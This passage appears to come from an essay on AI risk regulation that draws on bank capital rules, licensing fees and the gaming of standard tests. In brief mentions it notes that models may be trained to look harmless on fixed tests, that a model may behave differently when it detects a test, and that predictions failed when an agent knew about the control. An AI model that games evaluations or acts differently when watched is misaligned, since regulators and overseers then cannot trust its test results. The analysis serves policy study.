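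For both versions of the control, the predicted rate of harm was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate in live tests, the margin the researchers had registered in advance. The predictions failed when the agent knew about the control, and when live agents shared a workspace but each test run started with a clean one. "Harm" here meant breaking a rule in an isolated test environment, which is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the researchers' prediction could have turned out wrong.

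Regulators could also compare estimates without waiting for outcomes. The studies of German loans and joint lending both found bias by comparing what different banks reported about the same borrower. If several developers and independent teams estimated the uplift from the same model, a developer whose estimates were consistently the lowest would have to explain why.

Accurate forecasts of these smaller quantities would make an overall estimate more believable but would not validate it, because the developer could still have left out a scenario or treated related steps as independent. The banks' calm record before 2007 also suggests that forecasts that succeed in ordinary conditions may fail against a determined attacker.

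### The case against standard methods

International standards change slowly. The Basel reforms were agreed in December 2017, but according to BIS the output floor reaches its full 72.5% only in January 2028. Countries have not all kept to the same schedule, and the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, describes adoption as uneven. AI tests become obsolete much sooner. If a regulator had made Anthropic's automated research tasks compulsory at the start of 2026, the results could no longer have ruled anything out by April.

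A common method also spreads its errors to everyone who uses it. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. If their methods are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03%. If they all have to use the same method, it is 20%. The real difference is smaller because developers already share many tests and ideas, but a compulsory method would still make their approaches less varied.

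Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed test, or to look harmless on it. For public test questions, Emmerson and colleagues score only altered versions, because models may have memorised the originals. Keeping the test secret helps, but then an honest developer can't check its own model against it. Zhao (2023) analyses this trade-off for bank regulators. Publishing the regulator's model helps banks understand their own assets, but it also helps banks with bad assets manipulate their reports. In Zhao's analysis, the regulator does best to publish the model when its assessment rule is more likely to induce manipulation, and to keep it secret otherwise.

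A crude standard also gives careful developers less credit. Banks moved away from Basel I partly because it treated all loans in a group alike, whether safe or risky. If an AI company had to assume its safeguards were average, it would have less reason to build better ones.

These objections are strongest against compulsory capability tests, because the tests become outdated quickly and developers can train for them. They are weaker against standard figures for the number of attackers or the damage an attack does, which change more slowly and aren't affected by model training. Advance commitments and published alternatives largely avoid these objections, since developers can still adopt new methods as long as readers can see what changed.

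### Making compliance the profitable choice

A regulator could also change what developers stand to gain, without restricting their methods. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The licence sets how much the company can charge based on how its model performs on test data.

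Suppose the fee is $10 million, and a licence lets a company earn $30 million if its model passes a randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A company that knows its model has a 25% chance of passing expects to earn $7.5 million, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. One that knows its model has a 50% chance expects to earn $15 million, so it enters. The fee separates the two companies without the regulator having to ask how safe their models are.

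The paper proves when a regulator can design licences that attract every company that meets a requirement and keep out every company that doesn't. This is possible only if mixing two non-compliant models always gives another non-compliant result and, as a technical condition, the set of non-compliant results includes its own boundary. A requirement that a model's average score exceed some level meets the mixing condition, because mixing two models with averages at or below that level gives another average at or below it.

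Two models that each fail a checklist can pass it when used together. Suppose a model must respond safely to at least 75% of requests about weapons and 75% of requests about hacking. Model A scores 100% on weapons and 60% on hacking, and model B scores 60% on weapons and 100% on hacking, so both fail. But a company that sends each request to A or B with equal probability scores 80% on both categories and passes.

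The regulator can't exclude this mixture without excluding honest companies. If every licence loses money for A and for B, it also loses money for a random mixture of the two, since the mixture earns the average of their earnings. An honest company with a single model that scores 80% on both measures would produce the same results as the mixture, so it would lose money too and stay out. Requirements on a model's worst score across several groups have the same problem, and safety frameworks that set separate thresholds for several dangers look much like these requirements.

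The result depends on the strong assumptions that companies act rationally and know how their models will perform, that each company's outcome is independent of its competitors, and that the regulator sees only a model's behaviour on a sample of data. Singh and colleagues tried the method on rules about fairness and models that rely on misleading patterns in data, not on catastrophic risk.

The assumption about what companies know is the hardest to meet for the most serious dangers. A developer may not know whether its model has a dangerous capability, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe would expect to make money, so it would pay the fee.
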